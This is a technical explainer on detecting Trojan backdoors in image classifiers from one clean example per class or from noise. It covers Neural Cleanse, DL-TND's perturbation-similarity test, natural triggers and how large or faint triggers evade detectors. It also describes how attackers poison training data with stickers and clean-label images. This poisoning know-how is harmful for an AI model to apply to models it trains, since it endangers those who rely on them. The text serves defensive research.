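# Detecting Trojan backdoors in neural networks from one example per class or from no data

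## Trojan backdoors and what an inspector has to work with

A Trojan backdoor is hidden behaviour in a neural network that an attacker can activate with a chosen signal in the input, called the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary images about as well as one without, but when an image contains the trigger, it outputs a label the attacker picked in advance, called the target class. Attackers usually plant the backdoor through the training data, so someone who receives only the finished network can't see the evidence in that data.

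Many methods for finding backdoors need a large amount of training data. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed two detectors for inspectors who have little or none. Their data-limited TrojanNet detector (DL-TND) needs at least one clean image per class, and their data-free TrojanNet detector (DF-TND) can start from random noise. "TrojanNet" here means any network trained on poisoned data, not a specific architecture or attack.

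### A stop sign with a sticker

Suppose a company downloads a trained road-sign classifier from a model-sharing site. The classifier sorts signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The uploader has trained it to classify any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

*BadNets* (2017), the paper that introduced attacks of this kind, describes such a network, trained on a poisoned version of a set of 8,612 images of American traffic signs. Its average accuracy on signs without a sticker was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a clean network of the same design. When a stop sign carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, the network classified it as a speed limit in 90.3% of cases. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. A buyer who tests the downloaded network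 on pictures without stickers is unlikely to notice a 0.7-point drop in accuracy, and has no clean version to compare it with.

Retraining may not remove the backdoor either. In another experiment in *BadNets*, a user downloads the backdoored network for American signs and retrains its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. When the original network had no backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

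To create the backdoor, the attacker copies some training images, adds the sticker to each copy, changes its label to "speed limit" and mixes the copies back into the training set. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors over the whole set. A doctored image has the shape and colour of a stop sign but the label "speed limit", and only the sticker distinguishes it from a genuine stop sign. The network can fit both kinds of image by classifying a sign as "speed limit" when it has the sticker. A small number of doctored images can be enough, because training gives more weight to examples the network still gets wrong, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry explain in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019).

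A short formula describes the stamping of an image:

$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot d$$

Here x is the clean image as an array of pixel values, and x′ is the stamped one. The mask m is the same size as the image, with a 1 wherever the sticker goes and a 0 everywhere else. The pattern d contains the sticker's pixel values. The multiplication is entry by entry, so the sticker's pixels replace the original ones where m is 1 and the rest of the image stays the same.

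*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds a transparency α and replaces d in the formula with (1 − α)·d + α·x. With the mask set to 1 everywhere and α at 0.9, the trigger becomes a faint pattern over the whole picture.

Some triggers do not fit the formula. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three. One is a vintage photo filter, which changes every image in a different way. Another is a natural trigger, such as a green meadow that makes a classifier answer "wolf" for a sheep it would otherwise recognise. The third is a composite trigger, which combines features from two ordinary classes in one image. No single pair of m and d reproduces any of these, so a detector that searches for a mask and a pattern cannot recover them exactly.

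### Which inputs the backdoor affects

The attack success rate measures how well a backdoor works. Turner and colleagues define it as the share of test images that the network assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger, counting only images that do not belong to that class already:

$$\Pr\left[f(x') = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

where f(x′) is the network's answer, y the true class and t the target class. If 400 of 1,000 test signs are speed limits, the attacker puts the sticker on the other 600. If the network calls 540 of those speed limits, the rate is 90%.

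A class-agnostic backdoor works on inputs of every class, so any sign with the sticker is classified as a speed limit. A class-specific backdoor works only on chosen source classes, so the sticker might affect stop signs but not warning signs. To create one, the attacker adds what Fu and colleagues call cover samples, here warning signs that carry the sticker and keep their correct label. These train the network to ignore the sticker except on stop signs, which weakens the link between trigger and target class and makes the backdoor harder to find. *BadNets* reports the effect of its speed-limit trigger only on stop signs, so its results don't show which kind of backdoor its network learned.

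*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) uses "universal" for class-agnostic backdoors and "label-specific" for class-specific ones. Another type is the all-to-all attack, in which the trigger shifts every class to another one. In *BadNets*, the trigger made the network classify each handwritten digit as the next digit up, and the attack failed on only 0.56% of triggered images. Some detectors look for one suspicious target class, which an all-to-all attack does not have.

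### Poisoned images with correct labels

A stop sign labeled "speed limit" looks wrong to anyone who checks the training set. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls attacks that change the labels "dirty-label" and attacks that keep the correct labels "clean-label".

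Clean-label poisoning with a trigger is difficult. An attacker could put the sticker on genuine speed-limit signs and leave their labels alone, but the network can already recognise those signs without the sticker, so training does little to make it rely on the sticker. When Turner and colleagues tried this, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for only one class, even with a quarter of the images poisoned. They then made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger, either by using an image generator to blend them slightly towards another class or by adding small changes that confuse a separate classifier. The labels still look right to a person, but the network learns to rely on the trigger.

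The same term also covers an attack without any trigger. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) pick one test image for the network to misclassify. They alter a training image from another class so that it still looks like its own class to a person, but the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the test image. One such image was enough in all 1,099 trials when the victim retrained only the last layer of a dog-or-fish classifier. When the victim retrained every layer, the attack needed about 50 images and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

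Wang and colleagues cite and test this clean-label attack. Their results on "clean-label" networks therefore concern a different attack from a sticker that works on any image. Strictly speaking, these networks have no trigger for an inspector to recover.

### What the inspector can see

The company with the downloaded classifier has all of its weights. It can feed in any image, read every value inside the network and calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect those values.

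The two most important sets of values are the logits and the penultimate representation. The logits are raw scores, one for each class, and the network's output is the class with the highest score. A clean stop sign might give 7.1 for stop, 2.3 for speed limit and 0.4 for warning. The penultimate representation is the longer list of neuron outputs just before the final classification layers, called the head. It summarizes the image, and the head turns it into logits. There is some reason to expect traces of a backdoor in this representation. In the traffic-sign networks of *BadNets*, the last convolutional layer, which is slightly earlier, contained three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present.

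The company can't repeat the search for mislabelled images because it doesn't have the training data, and it can't run the one conclusive test because it doesn't have the trigger. Its task is to judge a whole network, which Xu and colleagues distinguish from screening a training set for poisoned examples and from screening inputs one at a time as they arrive.

The operator of the sharing site is in the same position with every upload. Fu and colleagues point out that uploaders often supply no test data, and that the operator could hardly collect any for some tasks, such as diagnosing a rare disease from images.

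### Four resources behind the word "data"

What an inspector has besides the weights differs from case to case, and the literature often runs four resources together.

Clean examples are images without a trigger from the classes the network distinguishes. DL-TND works with one clean example per class. For the sign classifier, that means three photographs, one each of a stop sign, a speed limit sign and a warning sign.

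Substitute images are real or realistic pictures from other sources, such as holiday photographs or another public dataset. They have the texture of natural images but aren't matched to the task.

Random noise is an array of random pixel values. Anyone who knows the network's input size can generate as much of it as they want.

The last resource is a collection of other trained networks that the inspector already knows to be clean or backdoored. The inspector can use it to train a detector, or only to calibrate one by measuring the scores that clean networks normally get. This resource is easy to overlook because it contains no images, but it can take far more work to assemble than a handful of photographs.

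In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues trained 1,000 clean and 1,000 backdoored networks of a single design on German traffic signs, and used half of them to build a detector. They optimised up to ten artificial images together with a small classifier. Each image is passed through the network being inspected, and the classifier uses the resulting logits to predict whether the network is clean. Inspecting a new network takes about 20 milliseconds and requires no clean images, but training the initial collection of networks requires many labelled images of signs.

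Xu and colleagues use a similar method, meta neural analysis. Their detector, MNTD, is trained on 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored "shadow" networks, which the inspector trains using a clean set equal to 2% of the original training data. The inspector randomly chooses the mask, pattern, transparency and target class for each backdoored network, so that the detector's training covers many kinds of attack. The shadow networks can be poor at the task itself. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their accuracy was 39%, compared with 61% for the networks under inspection.

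### What "data-free" means depends on who writes it

Wang and colleagues list three earlier detectors as needing no validation data (clean examples at inspection time): universal litmus patterns; DeepInspect, which trains a generator to reconstruct triggered images; and Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), which stimulates neurons one by one and monitors the output. Fu and colleagues, who present a data-free detector called FreeEagle, write that to the best of their knowledge DF-TND was the only earlier one.

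Sources disagree about how much clean data ABS needs. Fu and colleagues describe it as analysing activations on clean samples. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, says it requires one clean training input per label, while *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) lists it among methods that need few samples or even none. DL-TND also uses one image per class, so if the review is right, ABS belongs with DL-TND rather than DF-TND. The claim that DF-TND was the only data-free detector still looks too strong, mainly because of DeepInspect, which Xu and colleagues also mark as needing no clean data.

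In May 2026, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave a stricter definition of "data-free" in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, which presents a detector called HTell. They reserve the term for inspectors who have neither samples from the task nor substitutes that resemble them. Random noise is still allowed, and HTell uses it. By this standard, DF-TND is data-free when it starts from noise but not when it starts from a photograph, and Wang and colleagues tested it both ways. Yet Yu and colleagues also list universal litmus patterns among data-free methods. Their definition covers only what the inspector has during the inspection, not the labelled data used beforehand in a thousand training runs.

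For a company with one suspicious downloaded network, a detection method's requirements matter more than its label. The company can photograph three road signs in an afternoon, but it is unlikely to train two thousand classifiers to check one network.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each network a score, and a higher score means the network is more suspicious. For example, four backdoored networks might score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and five clean ones 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

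An inspector who flags every network that scores above 0.65 catches three of the four backdoored networks and flags none of the five clean ones, for a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all four but also flags two of the clean networks, which raises the rates to 100% and 40%. Wang and colleagues call the error rate on clean networks the "false negative rate", which normally means the share of backdoored networks that a detector misses. Their figures make sense only if the term means the false positive rate.

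AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The nine networks above form 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The backdoored network scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

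Kolouri and colleagues also reached 0.90 with ten patterns on traffic-sign networks of one design. When they replaced the optimised patterns with random noise and trained the same kind of classifier on the logits, the figure fell to 0.54, so unaltered noise revealed almost nothing about those networks. DF-TND also starts from noise but then alters it.

A detector that scores high on either measure can still give an inspector many false alarms, because backdoored networks may be rare. Yu and colleagues report a true positive rate of 99.03% and a false positive rate of 2.11% for HTell. Suppose a sharing site holds 10,000 networks and ten of them have backdoors. At those rates, HTell would flag about ten backdoored networks and 211 clean ones, so roughly one alarm in 22 would be real.

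AUROC also leaves out the choice of a threshold. A company that has downloaded a single network has nothing to rank, so it needs a threshold to decide whether that network has a backdoor. It can set one using other networks whose status it knows, which requires the hardest to get of the four resources, or it can compare the suspect network's classes with one another and check whether one stands out.

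## The shortcut hypothesis and the earlier test by trigger size

Comparing the classes of a single network works only if a backdoor makes its target class differ from the rest. Wang and colleagues expect it to. One sticker can make a backdoored network classify any sign as a speed limit sign, so they suppose that the network contains a shortcut, an easy route from any input to the target class. Their two detectors, DL-TND and DF-TND, look for signs of this shortcut without knowing the trigger. DL-TND compares two kinds of perturbation that should both use the shortcut, and DF-TND searches for inputs that produce unusually high activations.

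The hypothesis as they word it concerns backdoored networks only. A detector needs more than that:

1. A single change to the input moves images of every class to the target class.
2. This change is easier than the changes that ordinarily turn one class into another.
3. A search with access to the weights finds this change, or another that works as well.
4. Clean networks offer no change that is equally easy.

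A class-agnostic backdoor provides a route to the target class almost by definition, because its trigger is a change that moves inputs from any other class to the target. A class-specific backdoor provides a route only from its source classes. The other premises are empirical and also depend on how one measures "easy".

### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), measured it by size. (The first author is Bolun Wang, not the Ren Wang of the 2020 detectors.) Imagine road signs arranged along a line by their features, with stop signs at one end and speed limits at the other. In a clean network, a stop sign has to move a long way to become a speed limit. Training on doctored images adds a second direction, the presence of the sticker, and a short step in that direction leads to "speed limit" from anywhere on the line. In symbols:

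$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

Here δ with the subscript ∀→t is the smallest change that moves images of all classes to the target class t, and |T_t| is the size of the trigger. The right-hand side is the smallest change that does the same for any other class. The first inequality holds if the trigger works on practically every image, because the trigger is then one such change and the smallest can't be larger. The second inequality assumes that the attacker kept the trigger small and that no similarly small change would move all images to another class.

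The detector starts by treating one class as if it were the target. Using clean images x, it searches for a mask m and a pattern d that minimise

$$\ell\big(t,\, f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot d)\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the network assigns the stamped images to class t. The second is the mask's size (the sum of its entries) multiplied by a weight λ, so it penalizes larger masks. A solid 4-by-4 sticker has size 16. Entries can take any value between 0 and 1, so the search can adjust them gradually. The detector changes λ during the search so that the network still assigns more than 99% of the images to class t.

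It then repeats the search for every other class and compares the mask sizes. It takes the median size, measures how far each size lies from it, and multiplies the median of those distances by 1.4826 to get a unit of spread. A class counts as infected if its mask size is more than two units below the median.

Suppose the masks for stop, warning and speed limit have sizes 80, 70 and 14. The median is 70, the distances are 10, 0 and 56, and the unit is 14.8. "Speed limit" lies 3.8 units below the median, so the detector flags it. If the first two sizes were 90 and 60, the unit would be 44.5 and "speed limit" would lie only 1.0 unit below the median, although its mask would still be by far the smallest. With so few classes, the result depends heavily on how similar the clean classes' mask sizes are.

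Bolun Wang's team tested the method on six backdoored networks for digits, traffic signs and faces. The most suspicious class was more than three units from the median in all six, and less than two units from it in their clean counterparts. The team generally used the full training set for the search, which is far more data than one image per class.

The search did not always recover the attacker's trigger. On traffic signs, the original trigger had size 16 and the recovered mask 14.7. But on a face recogniser whose attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the original had size 3,481 and the recovered mask 311, and the recovered pattern appeared in a different part of the image. Both patterns still strongly activated the neurons in the second-to-last layer that were most involved in the backdoor. So the search can find a pattern that activates the backdoor without finding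 the attacker's trigger, and the backdoor may be easier to recognise from the network's internal activations than from the pixels.

### Large and faint triggers

An attacker can weaken the size test by using a larger trigger. Bolun Wang and colleagues enlarged a white-square trigger on 32-by-32 traffic-sign images from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. Beyond 14 by 14, the target class's mask was no longer small enough for the test to flag it. The largest detectable trigger depends on the size of the clean classes' masks. It covered 18% of the image for handwritten digits, which have ten classes, and at least 39% for a face recogniser with 1,283 classes.

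A trigger can be large without being conspicuous. Blending a pattern into the whole image at 20% strength corresponds to a mask with 0.2 in every entry. On a 32-by-32 image, the entries sum to about 205, more than the 196 for a solid 14-by-14 square. The search might find a smaller mask that works as well, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The outlier rule, which compares mask sizes across classes, became unreliable when the researchers planted separate backdoors for more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes. Every infected class still had a smaller mask than every clean one, but small masks were now too common to stand out as outliers.

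In a stronger criticism, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) report in *TABOR* that Neural Cleanse fails almost completely when triggers vary in size, shape and location, because its search runs into too many other patterns that also fool the network. However, Bolun Wang's team, which developed Neural Cleanse, had detected triangles and checkerboards on traffic signs without difficulty. Both teams were presenting their own detectors, so the safer result to rely on is the one for trigger size, which Bolun Wang's team reported against their own method.

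A strict limit on mask size misses large triggers, but allowing larger masks can cause many false alarms. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) examined networks from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In its second round, the polygon triggers ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let the ABS detector search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of 552 clean networks.

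Wang and colleagues wanted a rule that does not depend on the size of the perturbation. Their detectors no longer use size to decide the verdict, but size still influences which perturbation they find, because the search penalises large masks. For triggers that may be spread out, they suggest repeating the search with several values of λ.

### Universal perturbations in clean networks

The problem with generous limits suggests that clean networks have shortcuts too. Guo and colleagues point out that a trigger search always returns some pattern, whether or not anyone planted one. Finding a pattern therefore doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor, and detection depends on how good the pattern is.

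Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed how good it can be. They looked for a single perturbation v that, added to any image, usually changes the network's answer:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\left[f(x+v)\neq f(x)\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

The first condition limits the size of v to ξ, and δ is the share of images that may keep their label. The algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current v does not change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest addition to v that would, adds it, and scales the result back if its size exceeds ξ.

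Such perturbations changed the answers of six well-known networks on 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, with no pixel changing by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. In a separate test on one of these networks, a universal perturbation changed the answer on 85% of images, while a random one of the same overall strength did so on only 10%. The researchers attribute the gap to regularities in the borders between classes. The shortest paths across those borders from different images lie mostly in a small set of shared directions, so one perturbation can move many images across.

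A detector that checked only whether one change can make a network misclassify most images would flag all six networks. Unlike a backdoor, these universal perturbations only have to produce a wrong answer, not a particular class. Even so, in one network, most classes moved to one of a few "dominant labels", which the researchers suggest occupy large regions of the space of images. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) describes most images as moving to a single common class. A dominant label in a clean network could therefore look much like a backdoor's target class.

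Neural Cleanse is partly protected because it measures a trigger's size by summing the mask entries, and these perturbations have a large sum. Changing every pixel of a 224-by-224 image by 10 needs mask entries of at least 0.04, for a total of about 2,000, while a solid 24-by-24 sticker has size 576. The protection is lost if a clean network also responds to a small patch.

### Natural triggers

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found such patches. They downloaded 56 networks with no known poisoning, 40 of them image classifiers, and searched them for counterparts to 20 published attacks. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the network assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. By patch size, this network was easier to fool than the deliberately poisoned one they used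 for comparison, whose patch covered 4.6%.

That network was not unusual. Across 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best natural patch for each succeeded on 88% of images on average and on at least 76%, and the patches were no larger than those attackers use. Tao and colleagues conclude that all 56 networks have at least one "natural backdoor". Their definition is broad. It includes covering half of an image with half of another, which almost always changes the answer and which they call unsurprising. The small patches are more troubling for an inspector.

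They mainly blame the training data. They built patterns to fool three CIFAR-10 networks, and in most cases the same patterns also made five other networks with different designs misclassify more than 70% of images. The networks had apparently learned the same superficial features from the same pictures.

A natural trigger doesn't always set off a test that compares classes, because no class stands out if every class has a small patch. Neural Cleanse still found 24 natural backdoors in the downloaded networks, and another scanner found 65. Tao and colleagues found 315 with their own scanners, so they treat the lower numbers as a failure to detect. But an inspector who wants to know whether someone tampered with a network would consider each of the 24 a false alarm.

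Liu and colleagues show how a natural trigger can arise in a clean network. One clean TrojAI network had two classes of traffic sign, both blue octagons, which differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A search for a trigger between the two classes produced a patch resembling that symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse classified the network as backdoored. Up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in the same TrojAI round had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones.

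### Separating natural triggers from planted ones

Liu and colleagues respond by checking what the recovered trigger consists of. Their method, EX-RAY, first looks for the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. Copying those neurons' values from octagons of either class to octagons of the other must change the network's answer. EX-RAY then finds the set that separates ordinary octagons from octagons with the trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger is made of features that distinguish the classes anyway, and EX-RAY dismisses it as natural.

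In the tests, this removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. It requires clean images of every class, so it could help an inspector who has a few photographs but not one who has none.

One could also reply that the alarms are not false, because an attacker who finds a natural patch can exploit it without poisoning anything. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that natural triggers blur the distinction between a flawed network and an attacked one. They also write that trigger search was arguably the programme's most successful approach, so natural triggers did not make it useless. A company deciding whether to put a classifier in a car needs to know about a dangerous patch whoever is responsible for it, but a sharing site that wants to ban malicious uploaders also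 needs to know whether someone planted it.

Retraining might also help distinguish natural triggers from planted ones, but the sources disagree. Guo and colleagues write that ordinary defensive training largely removes natural triggers and leaves planted ones in place, while Liu and colleagues found planted backdoors easier to remove. When Tao and colleagues retrained a clean network on patches generated during training, the success rate of the best patch fell from 95% to 27%, and the network's accuracy fell by two percentage points. Such retraining makes a network safer, but whether a patch survives it can't yet show if the patch was planted or natural.

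This difficulty remains even if the verdict doesn't depend on trigger size. DL-TND's universal perturbation has to work on images from all the other classes, which should rule out a patch that only turns one blue octagon into another. But the 0.9% patch that moved nearly all of ImageNet to one class would meet that requirement. If perturbing a single image towards that class exploits the same features as that patch, a clean network could show the similarity that DL-TND uses as evidence of a backdoor.

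## Detection from one example per class by comparing universal and per-image perturbations

DL-TND tests every class as a possible backdoor target by computing two kinds of perturbation and comparing the activity they produce inside the network. A universal perturbation is a single mask and pattern that has to work on all images outside the class. A per-image perturbation is a mask and pattern computed for just one image. If the class is a backdoor's target, Wang and colleagues expect both kinds to exploit the backdoor's shortcut and produce nearly the same internal activity. For any other class, they expect the activity to differ.

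Let k be the class under test, D_k the inspector's clean images that the network assigns to k, and D_k− all the others. If the inspector has one photograph of each of three road signs and k is "speed limit", D_k contains one photograph and D_k− contains the other two.

### The universal perturbation

The inspector first looks for one mask m and one pattern d that minimise

$$\ell_{\text{atk}} + \bar{\ell}_{\text{atk}} + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

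The pattern's pixel values must lie between 0 and 255. Each mask entry should be 0 or 1, though the search allows values in between. The last term is the same sparsity penalty on mask size as in Neural Cleanse.

The first term covers the images outside class k:

$$\ell_{\text{atk}} = \sum_{x_i \in D_{k-}} \max\Big\{ f_{y_i}(x_i') - \max_{t \neq y_i} f_t(x_i'),\; -\tau \Big\}$$

Here x_i′ is the image x_i with the patch applied, f_t is the logit for class t, and y_i is the class the network predicted before the patch was applied. The difference inside the braces is the logit for y_i minus the largest logit among the other classes. It is positive while the network still predicts y_i and negative once the prediction changes.

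The confidence constant τ, which is zero or more, sets how far another class must lead the true class before a larger lead stops improving the search's objective. Without a patch, the stop sign with logits of 7.1 for stop, 2.3 for speed limit and 0.4 for warning contributes 7.1 − 2.3 = 4.8 to the sum. Suppose a patch changes the logits to 3, 6 and 1, so that the difference becomes 3 − 6 = −3. If τ is 2, the contribution is −2, its lowest possible value, and a larger lead for speed limit would not reduce it further. If τ is 0, the contribution reaches its lowest value as soon as the logit for another class ties with the one for stop.

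The second term covers the images of class k itself:

$$\bar{\ell}_{\text{atk}} = \sum_{x_i \in D_k} \max\Big\{ \max_{t \neq k} f_t(x_i') - f_k(x_i'),\; -\tau \Big\}$$

This difference is negative as long as class k has the highest score, so the term penalises a patch that changes the prediction for an image of class k. A sticker that turns every sign into a speed limit sign does well on both terms, because it changes the predictions for the stop sign and the warning sign but not for the speed limit sign.

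Neither term directly rewards moving the other images to a particular class. If the patch had turned the stop sign into a warning sign, with logits of 3, 1 and 6, the contribution would still be −2. Neural Cleanse rewards only moves into the class under test. The second term limits the destination indirectly, because a patch that turns everything into a warning sign would also change the speed limit sign. But a patch that swapped stop signs with warning signs and left speed limit signs alone would score as well as one that turned both into speed limit signs.

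### The per-image perturbations

Next, the inspector takes each image outside k separately and looks for a mask and pattern that send it to k. For an image x_i, the search minimises

$$\max\Big\{ \max_{t \neq k} f_t(x_i') - f_k(x_i'),\; -\tau \Big\} + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first part is the same formula that kept speed limit signs in their class. For a stop sign, its value starts at 4.8, and reducing it moves the model's prediction towards "speed limit". All the losses follow the design of an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner. Wang and colleagues describe this step as using images from class k, which must be a slip, since their loss is computed on the images outside k.

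With one image per class, a network with K classes needs K universal searches and K(K − 1) per-image searches, or K² in total. The three-class sign network needs nine searches, a ten-class network needs 100, and a 43-class network needs 1,849. A thousand-class ImageNet network would need a million, so the method can require a lot of computing even though it uses few images.

### The similarity score

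Each image outside k now has two altered versions, one with the universal perturbation u and one with its own perturbation s. The inspector runs both through the network, records the penultimate representation r of each, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$v_i = \cos\big(r(x_i^{u}),\, r(x_i^{s})\big) = \frac{r(x_i^{u})\cdot r(x_i^{s})}{\|r(x_i^{u})\|\;\|r(x_i^{s})\|}$$

Suppose the representation consists of only four neurons, and the two versions of the stop sign produce these values:

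| Class under test | With universal perturbation | With per-image perturbation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the backdoor | (0.2, 0.1, 0, 5) | (0.1, 0.3, 0, 4) | 0.998 |
| Another class | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 1, 0) | 0.14 |

In the first row, the products of matching entries add up to 20.05 and the vectors have lengths of about 5.005 and 4.012, so the cosine is 0.998. Nearly all of the sum comes from the fourth neuron, which has by far the largest entry in both vectors. In the second row, only the third neuron has a nonzero entry in both vectors. The products add up to 1, the lengths are 2.24 and 3.16, and the cosine is 0.14.

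The cosine compares directions and ignores lengths, so it doesn't matter that the fourth neuron reaches 5 in one case and 4 in the other. The two patches also don't have to look alike. Neural Cleanse had already recovered patterns that differed from the attacker's trigger but activated the same neurons, and comparing pixels would miss that similarity in activations.

### From scores to a verdict

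Each class k has one score for every image outside k. The inspector summarises these scores by a percentile, which Wang and colleagues call the detection index, and flags the network if the index of any class reaches a threshold. That class is then the suspected target.

For nine images, the sorted scores might be 0.20, 0.60, 0.93, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The 25th percentile is 0.93, the median 0.96 and the 75th percentile 0.97, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag the class on any of them. The two low scores barely affect these values, so the test can still detect a backdoor when a few per-image searches fail to find the shortcut. Using a lower percentile requires high similarity on more of the images. In the three-class sign network, each class has two scores, too few for a percentile to filter out an outlier.

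An inspector with no basis for choosing a threshold can apply an outlier rule like Neural Cleanse's to the indices of all classes. The published formula uses the absolute distance from the median, so it would also flag a class with unusually low similarity. The reasoning behind the method does not suggest that such a class is a target, and Neural Cleanse flags outliers on one side only.

### The argument premise by premise

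For the score to reveal a backdoor, five things have to hold:

1. One small change moves images of every other class to the target class.
2. The universal search for the target class finds this change, or another that activates the same neurons.
3. The per-image searches towards the target class find it too.
4. A perturbation that uses the shortcut largely determines the penultimate representation, whatever the picture shows.
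5. In clean networks, and for the other classes of a backdoored one, the two kinds of perturbation produce different representations.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the shortcut exists and that per-image perturbations use it. They support both hypotheses with measurements and plots but do not prove them. One plot shows the neuron outputs of five images under both kinds of perturbation. The outputs match closely for the target class, but not for another class of the same network or for a class of a clean network. In another plot, the similarity scores of the target class cluster near 1, while all other scores spread out around 0.

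The plots are consistent with the last two premises, at least for the networks shown. They do not establish that the shortcut causes the similarity, because the cosine could be high without it.

In pictures, the recovered universal perturbations share visible patterns with the planted triggers, although for complicated watermarks they were much sparser than the triggers. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) tested 240 networks and also reports that universal perturbations of backdoored networks tend to use the backdoor's shortcut. The universal perturbations that misled backdoored networks were smaller than those that misled clean ones.

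### Why a per-image search would take the shortcut

The premise about per-image searches is harder to justify. Even clean networks misclassify images after small changes computed separately for each image. These altered images are called adversarial examples, and backdoored networks have them too. A search that only has to change how the network classifies one photograph of a stop sign can use features peculiar to that photograph, such as a shadow that already looks a little like a digit.

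This becomes a problem when a patch smaller than the trigger is enough to change the class of a single image. Suppose the trigger has size 9, and the smallest ordinary patch that sends every image to "speed limit" has size 60. The universal search should then settle on the trigger or something like it. If the smallest ordinary patch that works on the stop sign alone has size 25, the per-image search should do the same. But if a patch of size 4 is enough for the warning sign, the per-image search need not find the trigger, and the similarity for that image may be low.

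The smallest patch that sends one image to class k is never larger than the smallest patch that sends all images to k, because the universal patch also works on each image separately. DL-TND therefore depends on a stricter condition than Neural Cleanse, which needs the trigger to be small compared with patches that move all images to a class. DL-TND also needs the trigger to be small compared with the patches that move most of the images one at a time.

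Some experiments suggest that attacks on single images often use the backdoor. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports results for attacks that could produce any wrong answer. On backdoored networks with ten classes, more than 40% of the altered images were classified as the backdoor's target class, compared with the roughly 11% expected if the wrong answers were spread evenly over nine classes. The altered images also had internal features similar to those of images with the trigger.

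*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents the same observation in much the same words, so it adds little independent support. To explain the observation, the paper speculates that training on the trigger creates "backdoor neurons", which an attack is more likely to activate than other neurons. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reviews earlier work on the reverse case, in which attacks on images that already carried the trigger often restored the original class but took substantially more steps than attacks on clean images.

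In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that aim for a specified target class, as DL-TND's per-image searches do. They compared an ordinary attack of this kind with one steered along the backdoor's internal direction, and found that both could converge on the same region of the network's internal representations. They also stress that an ordinary attack can exploit any weakness of the network, so it may not always converge there.

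Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) found more mixed results in *Odyssey*. They computed the smallest change to each image that moves it into another class. If the shortcut were usually the nearest way out of a class, this change should be much smaller in networks with a backdoor. In networks from an early round of TrojAI, the average was 40% smaller with a backdoor than without one (3.44 versus 5.73). In CIFAR-10 networks whose backdoor had a single target class, it was only 3% smaller.

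Edraki and colleagues also checked whether the perturbations for different images point the same way. They stacked the directions into a matrix and calculated how much of its total a few shared directions account for. They conclude that backdoors create a dominant direction. Yet for backdoors with a single target class, the first 100 directions accounted for 2% less of the total than in clean networks. They attribute this to a slightly more curved border, but the result is weak support for the idea that the perturbations point the same way.

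### What sparsity contributes

None of the distances in *Odyssey* accounted for how many pixels a change alters. A small sticker alters a few pixels by a lot, while many ordinary adversarial examples alter all pixels by a little. The sticker can be the larger change in overall strength even though it alters far fewer pixels.

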